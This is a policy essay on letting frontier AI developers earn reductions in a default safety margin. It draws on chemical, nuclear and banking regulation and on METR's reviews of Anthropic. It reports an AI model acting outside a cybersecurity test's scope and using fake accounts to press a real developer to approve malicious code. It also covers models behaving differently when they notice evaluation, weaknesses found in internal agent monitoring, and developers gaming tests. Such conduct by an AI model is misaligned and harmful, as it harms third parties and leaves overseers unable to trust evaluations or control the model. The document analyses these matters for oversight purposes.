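The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes in advance how much each kind of test can reduce a safety margin. Under the EU's chemicals law, a company estimates the concentration at which a substance should do no harm in lakes and rivers. To do this, it divides the lowest result from its laboratory tests by an assessment factor. REACH Online's *Step 3*, which reproduces the legal text, describes this factor as the difference between laboratory results for a few species and the predicted no-effect concentration for the environment.

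ECHA's guidance starts with a factor of 1,000 if the company has only short-term tests on algae, water fleas and fish. One long-term test on fish or water fleas can lower the factor to 100. Long-term results for two of the three groups lower it to 50, and results for all three lower it to 10. Long-term results for many more species can lower it further.

A short-term result is the concentration that harms or kills half of the organisms, while a long-term result is typically the highest tested concentration with no observed effect. The following example uses an invented substance, with concentrations in micrograms per liter. Water fleas are the most sensitive group in the short-term tests.

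| Evidence | Lowest result | Factor | Safe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term tests on all three groups | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Add a long-term test on water fleas | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Add a long-term result for algae | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| Add a long-term test on fish, good result | 150 | 10 | 15 |
| Add a long-term test on fish, bad result | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |

The last two rows show what the company risks by running the fish test. The factor falls from 50 to 10 in both rows, but if fish turn out to be much more sensitive to long-term exposure than the short-term tests suggested, the safe level also falls, from 4 to 1.5. Because the factor shrinks fivefold, the safe level drops whenever the new result is less than a fifth of the previous lowest result, which here means below 40.

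Suppose the company expects its substance to reach 3 micrograms per liter in a river. The substance passes after the algae result, but a bad fish result would make it fail. A company that suspected fish were sensitive would prefer to stop before that last test. EU law partly prevents this by requiring more data from companies that make or import larger quantities, so the assessment factors are only one reason to test.

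Under the guidance, the company gets the factor of 100 only if its first long-term test covers the group that was most sensitive in the short-term tests. If it had tested fish first, it would have had to keep dividing its water flea result by 1,000. An AI regulator could likewise give credit for a long trial only if the trial covered the kind of attack in which the model had looked most dangerous.

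The size of a reduction has little to do with how much effort the evidence takes. The standard algae test lasts about three days and gives both a short-term and a long-term result. The company in the example therefore already had a long-term algae result when it finished the water flea test, and could move from 100 to 50 without another experiment.

ECHA allows other factors if the company can justify them, for instance with evidence from closely related compounds. It is more careful about nanomaterials, which consist of extremely small particles. A company that wants to use data on the ordinary form of a substance has to give scientific reasons, because the small particles may behave differently. An AI developer that relies on tests of an earlier model faces a similar problem, because the new model may behave differently.

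European officials revised the EU's technical guidance, first published in 1996, in light of risk assessments for about 100 existing substances and hundreds of new ones. They can also rely on standard methods. Guidance on water limits from RIVM (2018), the Dutch national public health institute, lists established guidelines for tests on aquatic life in an appendix.

### Two percent of a reactor's power

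A nuclear plant's license limits how much heat its reactor may produce. Since 1974, Appendix K of the US reactor regulations (10 CFR 50) has set out how a plant can calculate whether its emergency cooling would work after a major loss of coolant. The calculation had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the accident began, because plants can't measure their power perfectly and a reactor that appears to be at 100% may be slightly above it.

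To work out the reactor's power, operators need to know how much water flows into the system. Traditionally they measured the drop in pressure as the water passed through a narrowed section of pipe, called a venturi. By the late 1990s, manufacturers were offering ultrasonic meters that they said were more accurate. The Comanche Peak plant in Texas used one to win an exemption from the 102% rule, and in 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let one of the plant's reactors produce 1% more power.

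Other owners wanted the same treatment, so in *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) the commission changed the rule for all plants. A plant may now assume less than 102% if it demonstrates that the lower figure covers the error in its power measurement, but it may never assume less than 100%.

For example, the owner of a reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat had to assume 3,060 in the accident calculation, a 2% margin for measurement error. If a new meter cuts that error to 0.5%, the owner can apply to raise the licensed power to about 3,045 megawatts, because 3,045 plus 0.5% is about 3,060. If approved, the reactor can produce 1.5% more power with the same accident calculation.

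Each gain was small, but many plants applied for one. NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists 73 increases of this type between 1999 and 2021, nearly all between 1.3% and 1.7%. Together they add roughly 3,460 megawatts of heat. At the list's overall ratio of heat to electricity, that is about 1,150 megawatts of electricity, or the output of one large reactor. Four other, larger increases each included 1.7% from better measurement.

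The NRC could be generous because the margin was one of many. For instance, Appendix K also required plants to add 20% to a standard estimate of the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. Experiments since 1974 suggested that the cautious assumptions together overstated the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. A 1% change in power altered that temperature by only about 15 degrees.

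### When the better meter was wrong

Westinghouse sold Crossflow, one of the two ultrasonic designs that the NRC approved. The Braidwood and Byron plants in Illinois began using it in 1999 and 2000 to correct their venturis, which can give false readings when deposits build up inside. The NRC did not have to review each plant's plans for this use.

In August 2003, the Braidwood and Byron plants reported that they had been running above their licensed power. The reactors had done so for several years. *CROSSFLOW*, a draft NRC evaluation (Lyon, 2006), puts the excess at 1.07% and 1.21% for the two Braidwood reactors and 2.62% and 1.88% for the two at Byron. By 2007, *SRXB Hot Topics*, an internal NRC summary, counted six plants that had exceeded their power limits because of Crossflow.

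The manufacturer had calibrated the meter in a laboratory with long, straight sections of pipe, where water flows in a predictable pattern. Plants rarely have such sections. In some plants the water swirled, and in others noise disturbed the ultrasonic signal. The manufacturer argued that the laboratory calibration still held wherever the meter gave steady readings. But some plants exceeded their limits even though the manufacturer believed the meter was in a suitable place, and the NRC staff rejected the argument.

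Byron and Braidwood had used Crossflow only to correct their readings, so their accident calculations still contained the full 2% margin. One Byron reactor still exceeded that margin. A plant that had already used 1.5 percentage points of its margin to raise its power would have had only half a point left to cover the same error. A regulator that accepts evidence from a faulty instrument therefore shrinks the margin at the plants that most need it.

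In September 2007 the NRC suspended its approval of Crossflow for new uses. One of its main objections was to the assumption that laboratory results would hold without further calibration in the plant. The NRC also reexamined Caldon's competing design and found it sound. The Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska had received approval for a power increase in January 2004, but gave it up four months later, before using it, after learning that its Crossflow meter might not be accurate enough.

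The NRC considered the danger small. By its rule of thumb, 2.62% more power would raise the peak temperature by about 40 degrees, while the other cautious assumptions provided hundreds of degrees of margin. The reduction did little harm because the NRC had left those assumptions in place.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules to remove what its chairman called "unnecessary conservatism". According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), plants could change some calculation methods without the NRC review they now need if they had an acceptable program for checking the methods and measuring their uncertainty. The Byron and Braidwood plants are a reason for caution, because the NRC had not reviewed how they would use the meter.

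### Writing down why the default exists

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, published *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* in 1994. The report, whose appendix compared EPA to a traveler leaving early for the airport, advised EPA to keep using defaults, to state openly whenever it used one, and to explain the scientific and policy reasons for each. It also called for more formal criteria for departing from a default, so that officials wouldn't do so case by case without a record, but warned against turning those criteria into inflexible rules.

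When the NRC wanted to relax the 2% margin in its nuclear rule, its staff searched the records of the 1970s hearings and found no explanation for the number. The original text allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggested that the margin might cover other uncertainties too. The NRC eventually decided that measurement error was the only likely reason for the margin. If it was wrong, a perfect flow meter would have justified removing a margin that also protected against something else. A regulator that starts an AI developer at a margin of ten should therefore record which uncertainties the ten covers, as the invented schedule does with its 100 points.

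EPA's 2005 *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* changed how the agency uses defaults for chemicals that may cause cancer. Assessors previously started with the default and asked whether the evidence justified leaving it. They now analyze all the relevant evidence first and use a default only if important information is missing or too uncertain. The order makes no difference when the evidence is strong, but when it is mediocre, the older approach tends to keep the default, while the newer one makes it easier for officials to decide that they know enough. An AI regulator that wants developers to carry the burden of proof should start with the default.

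### What frontier AI lacks

A pesticide's chemistry doesn't change after testing, so EPA could propose in 2019 to rely on a 1981 study of metolachlor's effects on rats. People may use more metolachlor or spray it on new crops, but officials can adjust for that without repeating the study. An AI model's test results, by contrast, go out of date as tools improve. Developers also replace their models within months, whereas pyrethroid manufacturers could spend a decade earning a reduction in the safety margin because they expected to keep selling the same products.

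Toxicologists can also repeat one another's tests, and two competent laboratories that follow the same guideline for water fleas should get similar results. AI companies still choose their own prompts, tools and number of attempts. A model may also recognize that it is being evaluated and behave differently, which isn't a concern with water fleas. Regulators have far fewer frontier models to learn from than the hundreds of chemicals behind the European guidance, and each new generation of models differs from the last in ways that might matter.

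Engineers can measure reactor power in more than one way, so they could eventually show that Crossflow was wrong and by how much. Nobody can measure the yearly risk that an AI model will cause a mass-casualty attack. If a developer's estimate were too low by a factor of five, years might pass without an attack or any other sign of the error.

The Crossflow failure is especially relevant to interpretability because researchers calibrate their tools on models with planted problems, much as Westinghouse calibrated its meter in long pipes. The tools may work less well on problems that arise naturally. The NRC responded to the Crossflow failure by demanding calibration under working conditions. Doing the same for interpretability tools would require confirmed cases of natural misbehavior in large models, and such cases are still scarce.

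A reactor also has other protections if one margin turns out to be too small. Likewise, an AI developer whose tests understated a model's abilities may still have filters on dangerous answers, limits on who can use the model and staff who watch for abuse. A regulator could let a developer with good capability tests reduce some of those protections while keeping others, as the NRC did with reactors. There would be far fewer protections to keep if the developer had published the model's weights.

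Some AI tests come closer to the conditions in chemical and nuclear regulation. A simulated network is the same for every model, and any laboratory with access can repeat the attack and count the successful runs. A regulator could set up a European-style table of safety factors for such tests, with a large factor for a few short attempts and smaller ones as developers add longer runs, bigger budgets and different networks. But each result would need an expiry date, unlike ECHA's results for water fleas.

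## How could developers game the margin, and what would stop them?

Bank regulators have given companies more freedom than pesticide or nuclear regulators have. Since the 2000s they have let large banks use their own risk estimates to reduce a safety margin, and many banks used this freedom to understate their risk.

### Banks that graded their own loans

A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international minimums. Under its standard rule, a bank that lends €100 million to companies without credit ratings needs €8 million of capital. The Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank replace the standard figure with one based on its own estimate of how likely each borrower was to default. If the bank's model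 implied half the standard risk, the bank needed only €4 million.

German banks needed supervisors' approval to use their own models, so they introduced them over several years, one group of loans at a time. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compares loans under a bank's own models with loans the same bank still had under the standard rule. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. Loans made under the models also required less capital than loans made under the standard rule, but defaulted more often.

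The banks charged higher interest on the loans made under their own models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had told their supervisors. Some of the error may still have been honest, since a financial crisis began soon after the models were introduced, though the crisis hit both groups of loans.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), by Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a similar pattern in the United States. It compared banks' estimates of the chance of default on loans they had made jointly. These estimates should be about the same because the banks are lending to the same borrower, but banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates, tended to give lower ones. Across a whole portfolio, the difference was as large as one percentage point, enough to improve the capital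 ratio on those loans by up to a third.

An AI regulator can't repeat that comparison directly, because each company tests its own model. But it could send every company's testing team the same reference model and see which teams reported low scores. The teams would probably try harder than usual if they knew who had sent the model, so this would be better at revealing poor methods than at revealing deliberate laziness.

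### A floor and a rising multiplier

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a floor for a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's own models can't reduce that total below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. The bank with €100 million of loans would need at least €5.8 million of capital if those were its only loans, whatever its model predicted.

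This floor is much stricter than the one in the invented reduction schedule for AI, where evidence can lower the margin from 10 to about 2.1. With a floor at 72.5% of the default, the margin couldn't fall below 7.25, and the developer could get credit for only 26 of its 100 points. The first laboratory trial with novices is worth 30 points, so the developer would have no reason to pay for further evidence. A high floor limits what a company can gain from honest evidence as much as what it can gain by cheating.

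The Basel floor applies to the final requirement, whereas the floor in the schedule applies only to the multiplier, so a developer could get around the schedule's floor by understating its best estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer's honest estimate is 4 in a million. With a margin of 3.7, its assumed risk is almost 15 in a million, and it fails. If it reports 2.5 in a million instead, its assumed risk falls to just over 9 in a million and it passes, with the margin still well above the floor. To prevent this, the regulator would need its own crude standard estimate, perhaps based on tests that its staff run on every model, and a rule that no developer's assumed risk may fall below a set fraction of that estimate.

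The committee's other remedy is to penalize banks whose forecasts fail. Under rules it adopted in 1996, a bank that used its own model for its trading business had to make a daily forecast of the loss it expected to exceed on only one day in 100. Its required capital was based on at least three times the forecast loss, and the multiplier rose if actual losses exceeded the forecast too often.

| Days in the last 250 with a loss above the forecast | Multiplier |
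|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4 |

If a bank's model is accurate, its losses should exceed the forecast on two or three days a year, with about an 11% chance of exceeding it on five or more. If losses exceed the forecast on 3% of days, the chance of five or more is about 87%, so the rule catches most models that are seriously flawed within a year. But the penalty is weak. A bank that reports half its true risk and gets the highest multiplier still needs only two-thirds as much capital as an honest bank with a multiplier of three. So supervisors also have to be able to make the bank fix its model.

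A regulator could check forecasts of capability this way, but nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophes, because a developer won't have 250 chances to be wrong about those. Before release, a developer might name 20 tasks and state, for each, a success rate that it is 95% confident nobody outside the company will exceed within six months. A well-calibrated developer would be wrong about one task on average, and about four or more less than 2% of the time. If its supposed 95% bounds were really 75% bounds, a common mistake among experts, it would have a 77% chance of being wrong about four or more.

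The developer could avoid misses by making every forecast very high, but it would then have to use those high figures in its risk estimate. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but one new tool might push results above several forecasts at once. If a single tool causes four misses, a regulator should count them as closer to one miss than to four.

### Reporting the results that help

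The simplest way to game the margin is to leave out bad results or describe them generously. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

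The miscount may well have been an accident, and Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its evidence was poor. A regulator deciding whether to reduce the margin should give the survey no credit. Otherwise, the company would learn that a weak study is good enough whenever other people's work supports the same conclusion.

A company can also be more confident in public than in private. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it seemed plausible the company had exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Readers of the public version would have learned that the estimate was below two, but not how close it was.

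Repeated testing is harder to spot. Suppose safe models pass a test 90% of the time and dangerous ones pass 10% of the time. A single pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. But if a company runs the test five times and reports only the best result, a dangerous model has a 41% chance of passing at least once, and the reported pass multiplies the odds by only 2.4. With 20 runs the factor is about 1.1, so a pass is very little evidence of safety.

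If the company reported every run, the regulator would draw the opposite conclusion. One pass and four failures multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by 729, provided the runs are independent. The company can obscure the record by testing slightly different versions of the model and calling each one a separate product, or by changing the prompts after each failure.

A developer can also put little effort into eliciting a model's dangerous capabilities, since a test that misses them saves it money. Weak elicitation is hard to punish because it looks the same as inexperience.

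### Arguments written backward

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, has a more general objection to safety cases. He thinks writing one would harm researchers' judgment, because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He also worries that people build tests that would support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change what anyone did if they were bad. He would rather companies report the risks they see, partly because he doubts they will be able to write strong safety cases in time.

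Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote *Affirmative safety*, expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them made him confront problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once a model is widely used. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that a written argument exposes hidden assumptions and makes it easier to see which parts of the argument fail when a piece of evidence changes. But Clymer also favors risk reports in the near term, because they take less work and are more politically feasible.

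Changing the document's name doesn't remove the temptation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its section on misaligned models around eight reassuring claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the company's threat modeling is "sufficient". The report does list limitations, such as the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, but it is organized mainly to defend the reassuring claims.

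That is acceptable if someone competent argues the other side. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs already require a dissenting report from another team. A regulator could also require the developer to state, before each study, which result would count against it. If the developer can't name such a result, or names one that is very unlikely, the study deserves no points.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

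METR has come closest to doing this job for a frontier company. On October 20, 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

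A regulator setting a margin should care more about the reason for the agreement than about the agreement itself. Anthropic might earn a reduction for its evidence about capabilities, but based on this review it should earn little for safeguards or alignment. Even the reduction for capabilities would be fragile. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic in judging that Mythos 5 probably could not automate long research projects reliably.

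The October review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

METR's next assessment was much more thorough, but the public saw less of the evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

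Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable, since publishing details of faster AI research could be dangerous. But other researchers then have to trust METR's judgment, and they can't tell whether another reviewer would have read the evidence differently. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

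Secrecy was less of a problem in an earlier exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR reported that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Whether the public can see the evidence may therefore depend a lot on the subject.

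METR's Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge the investigators. If investigators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly investigator and few people will notice. She also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

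A regulator could handle genuine secrets by having its own staff read the unredacted evidence. If the developer refuses, the evidence should not reduce the margin, because otherwise the developer could redact whatever weakened its case and still get a smaller margin.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The team has company laptops and can use internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories defined in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those of the November assessment, in which Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

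OpenAI then made agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

People inside a company can discover things that outsiders wouldn't know to ask for. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

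Sometimes a developer finds evidence it had missed just by preparing material for outside assessors. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company noticed that its search had missed a set of records. Those records contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

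*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Accountants with ties as close as some of these would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

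The November assessment supports part of this criticism. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic had offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that member's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

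METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in 2026, which a captured reviewer is unlikely to do. Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but it has been a useful source of information, and an agency with legal powers could use that information to decide how much of a margin to remove. The agency should also choose the assessors and guarantee their access, so that they can't lose the next job because of an unwelcome report.

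Good experimental evidence supports changing who chooses and pays auditors. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes a two-year trial in which the regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

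The pool of AI experts is small, however, and random assignment can't ensure that assessors have no ties to the companies they review. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the report about California's AI law, one author has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI. A regulator could make assessors wait before joining a company they have reviewed, but it would have to pay them enough to accept that condition.

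### What governments could demand

The European Commission already has legal powers that METR lacks. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It could use these powers to obtain a private version of a risk report or repeat a suspicious test.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access isn't enough, because developers still decide what counts as a conclusive test and which of their judgments to explain. For instance, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's dangerous abilities. That was cautious, since a refusal might hide real ability, but OpenAI's report on the model didn't distinguish this choice from a purely technical step. If another company counted refusals as failures, its model would look safer only because of how it was scored. Martino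 Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where such judgments arise and to require every developer to record its choice on each. For a safety margin, the list would also need to fix some of the choices, including how to count refusals.

Legal powers are also valuable because companies can withdraw voluntary access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AISI access, days before Anthropic's chief executive promised to admit outside evaluators.

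An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defense against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This resembles an earned reduction, except that certification reduces the developer's liability instead of its required safeguards.

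If developers could choose among several certifiers, they would tend to pick a lenient one, and a strict certifier might run out of customers. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation, but might not discover the leniency until a certified model had done damage. AB 1405, another 2025 bill, would address part of this problem by requiring AI auditors to enroll with the state and giving the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. That would make it harder for a bad auditor to find new clients who didn't know its record, but companies would still choose and pay their own auditors.

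### Matching rules to tricks

Registering tests in advance would stop a developer from choosing its measure of success after seeing the results. Before each study, the developer would register the exact model version, tasks, budget, number of attempts and stopping rule. But the developer could still run tests privately first and register only the ones it expected the model to pass. Developers would therefore also have to report every run of the same test, including pilots and runs on closely related versions of the model.

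That duty is hard to enforce because developers run tests on their own computers. Assessors with access to internal records could compare the reported runs with the computing logs, and an employee who knew about a hidden run could report it. The regulator could also keep some tasks secret until the day of the test so that developers couldn't rehearse them.

Outside replication works best against exaggerated results and weak elicitation. A regulator doesn't need to repeat every study. If four of a developer's 20 studies were misleading and outsiders repeated five at random, they would have a 72% chance of picking at least one misleading study, though they would still have to recognize that it was misleading. Outsiders who use the developer's own tools may repeat its mistake, much as laboratory calibration could not reveal what was wrong with the Crossflow meters in real plants.

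Reductions that expire when a model changes would prevent a developer from testing a weak version and then selling a stronger one. Developers could try to get around this rule with small updates. If only updates that improved scores by 5% or more triggered new tests, a developer could release ten updates of 4% each and raise scores 48% above those of the tested version. The regulator should therefore compare every update with the version that outsiders last tested, not the previous update.

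Restoring the margin after an incident punishes a developer whose evidence turned out to be wrong, and the regulator doesn't have to prove bad faith. The regulator does have to work out which evidence the incident undermined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by AISI, Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

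The incident is strong evidence against any claim that the model stays within its instructions, and a developer that had earned points for such a claim should lose them. It is not evidence that the usual cybersecurity safeguards fail, because they were off and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

This rule gives companies a reason to hide incidents, or not to look for them. Anthropic would not have learned of its fourth break-in if it had stopped after the first search. Suppose a restored margin costs a developer $20 million, and other people have a one-in-four chance of discovering an incident it keeps quiet. Hiding the incident is then cheaper on average unless discovery costs the developer more than $80 million in total. Regulators can raise that cost with fines, and they can make reporting less expensive by restoring fewer points when the developer reports promptly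 and explains the cause. They shouldn't waive the restoration completely, because the incident weakens the evidence no matter who reports it.

### Whether regulators have the people

All of this takes expert time. METR's November assessment took around 27 person-weeks to answer one broad question about one company. If a regulator supervised ten developers, each with four major releases a year and four threat models per release, it would face 160 such reviews a year. At 27.5 person-weeks each, they would occupy 100 people for 44 weeks. The EU code's drafters wanted 100 people for the Commission's whole safety unit, which would also have to write rules and investigate incidents.

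A regulator could save time by reviewing only the studies that developers use to claim large reductions and by reusing reviews when two models are similar. It could also charge developers for the reviews. If it still had a backlog, the default margin should stay in place until someone had read the evidence. If reductions instead took effect automatically after, say, 60 days without an answer, developers could get them unreviewed by overwhelming a small office with long documents.

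Developers would reasonably complain about waiting for an understaffed agency. A legislature that wants a reducible margin has to pay for the reviewers. Without them, the default margin becomes a permanent penalty for honest developers, or officials start approving every request and the review becomes a formality.

### When reviewers disagree

Competent reviewers will sometimes reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's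 policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

If the rule were to adopt the most pessimistic review, a developer would want as few reviewers as possible, because adding reviewers usually raises the highest estimate of a risk even if nobody has learned anything new. If reviewers' estimates varied with a σ of 0.7, as in the earlier calculations, the highest of two would typically be about 1.5 times the middle of the range, and the highest of five about 2.3 times. If the reviews were averaged instead, a developer would have a reason to add friendly reviewers to dilute a harsh review.

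It would be better to treat a disagreement as uncertainty that the evidence hasn't yet removed. For instance, according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the cybersecurity test. Either better training has improved the models, or they have become better at noticing that they are being tested. Only the first explanation would justify reducing the margin. Until someone settles the question, the developer should keep the margin points assigned to this uncertainty.

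The regulator could ask both sides what result would change their minds, then have the developer pay for that study. In this case, researchers might suppress the newer models' internal signs of suspecting a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rerun the cybersecurity test on an isolated network. If the models then misbehaved, that would support the second explanation. If they didn't, that would support the first, but less strongly.

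One reviewer shouldn't be able to block a reduction forever. If a reviewer can't name any result that would persuade them, or the study clearly favors the developer, an official should decide by a fixed date and publish the reasons along with the dissent. The regulator could later use the dissent to check which reviewers had been right and give their judgments more weight the next time.

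## When is a fixed threshold the better rule?

By the rough count above, a regulator would need about 100 reviewers to administer a reducible margin for ten developers. To enforce a compute threshold, it would need one number from each developer and a few people to check the numbers. A small agency might therefore protect the public better with the threshold, even though it is cruder, because the agency would have enough staff to enforce it.

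### Deciding before or after the fact

The legal economist Louis Kaplow analyzed this kind of choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which compares rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, with standards, such as a ban on driving at "excessive" speed. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterward. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the problem and choose the number, but a standard takes more work to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would consider excessive and the court has to work it out again in each case. Kaplow's analysis favors rules where the same situation comes up often, and standards where cases are rare and unlike one another.

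A detailed rule for frontier AI might be out of date before it pays for itself. Suppose the rule costs $20 million to write and saves $100,000 per review, and ten developers would need a total of 160 reviews a year. Recovering the cost would take 200 reviews, or 15 months. The risk of becoming outdated hardly matters for a compute threshold, because it costs so little to write.

Kaplow also points out that a rule can be complicated, so a reducible margin can still be a rule. The EU code's "appropriate" margin is a standard, because officials have to decide case by case what the word means. The invented reduction schedule is mostly a rule, since a developer can look up how much a laboratory trial would reduce the margin before paying for it, but officials would still have to judge whether the trial was good enough.

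Companies would bargain over that judgment. A large developer can hire experts to argue that its study deserves 30 points rather than 15, and the official deciding may hope to work there one day. A small developer with equally good evidence might get fewer points. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations leaves much less to argue about, and a company can find out whether its model would exceed it before spending anything on training.

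### One threshold for every company

Fixed thresholds are comparable between companies only if the companies use the same ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares three companies' cybersecurity policies. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross the first threshold but not the second. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cybersecurity threshold, although the company continued to run tests. The paper argues that these differences let a company release a model on weaker terms while claiming to be as careful as its rivals, which pressures them to follow.

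It proposes a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, and companies could still be stricter. For each route of attack, the calculation is:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the expected yearly damage with the model minus the expected yearly damage without it. In a hypothetical example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $200 million. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $450 million, so the model adds $250 million.

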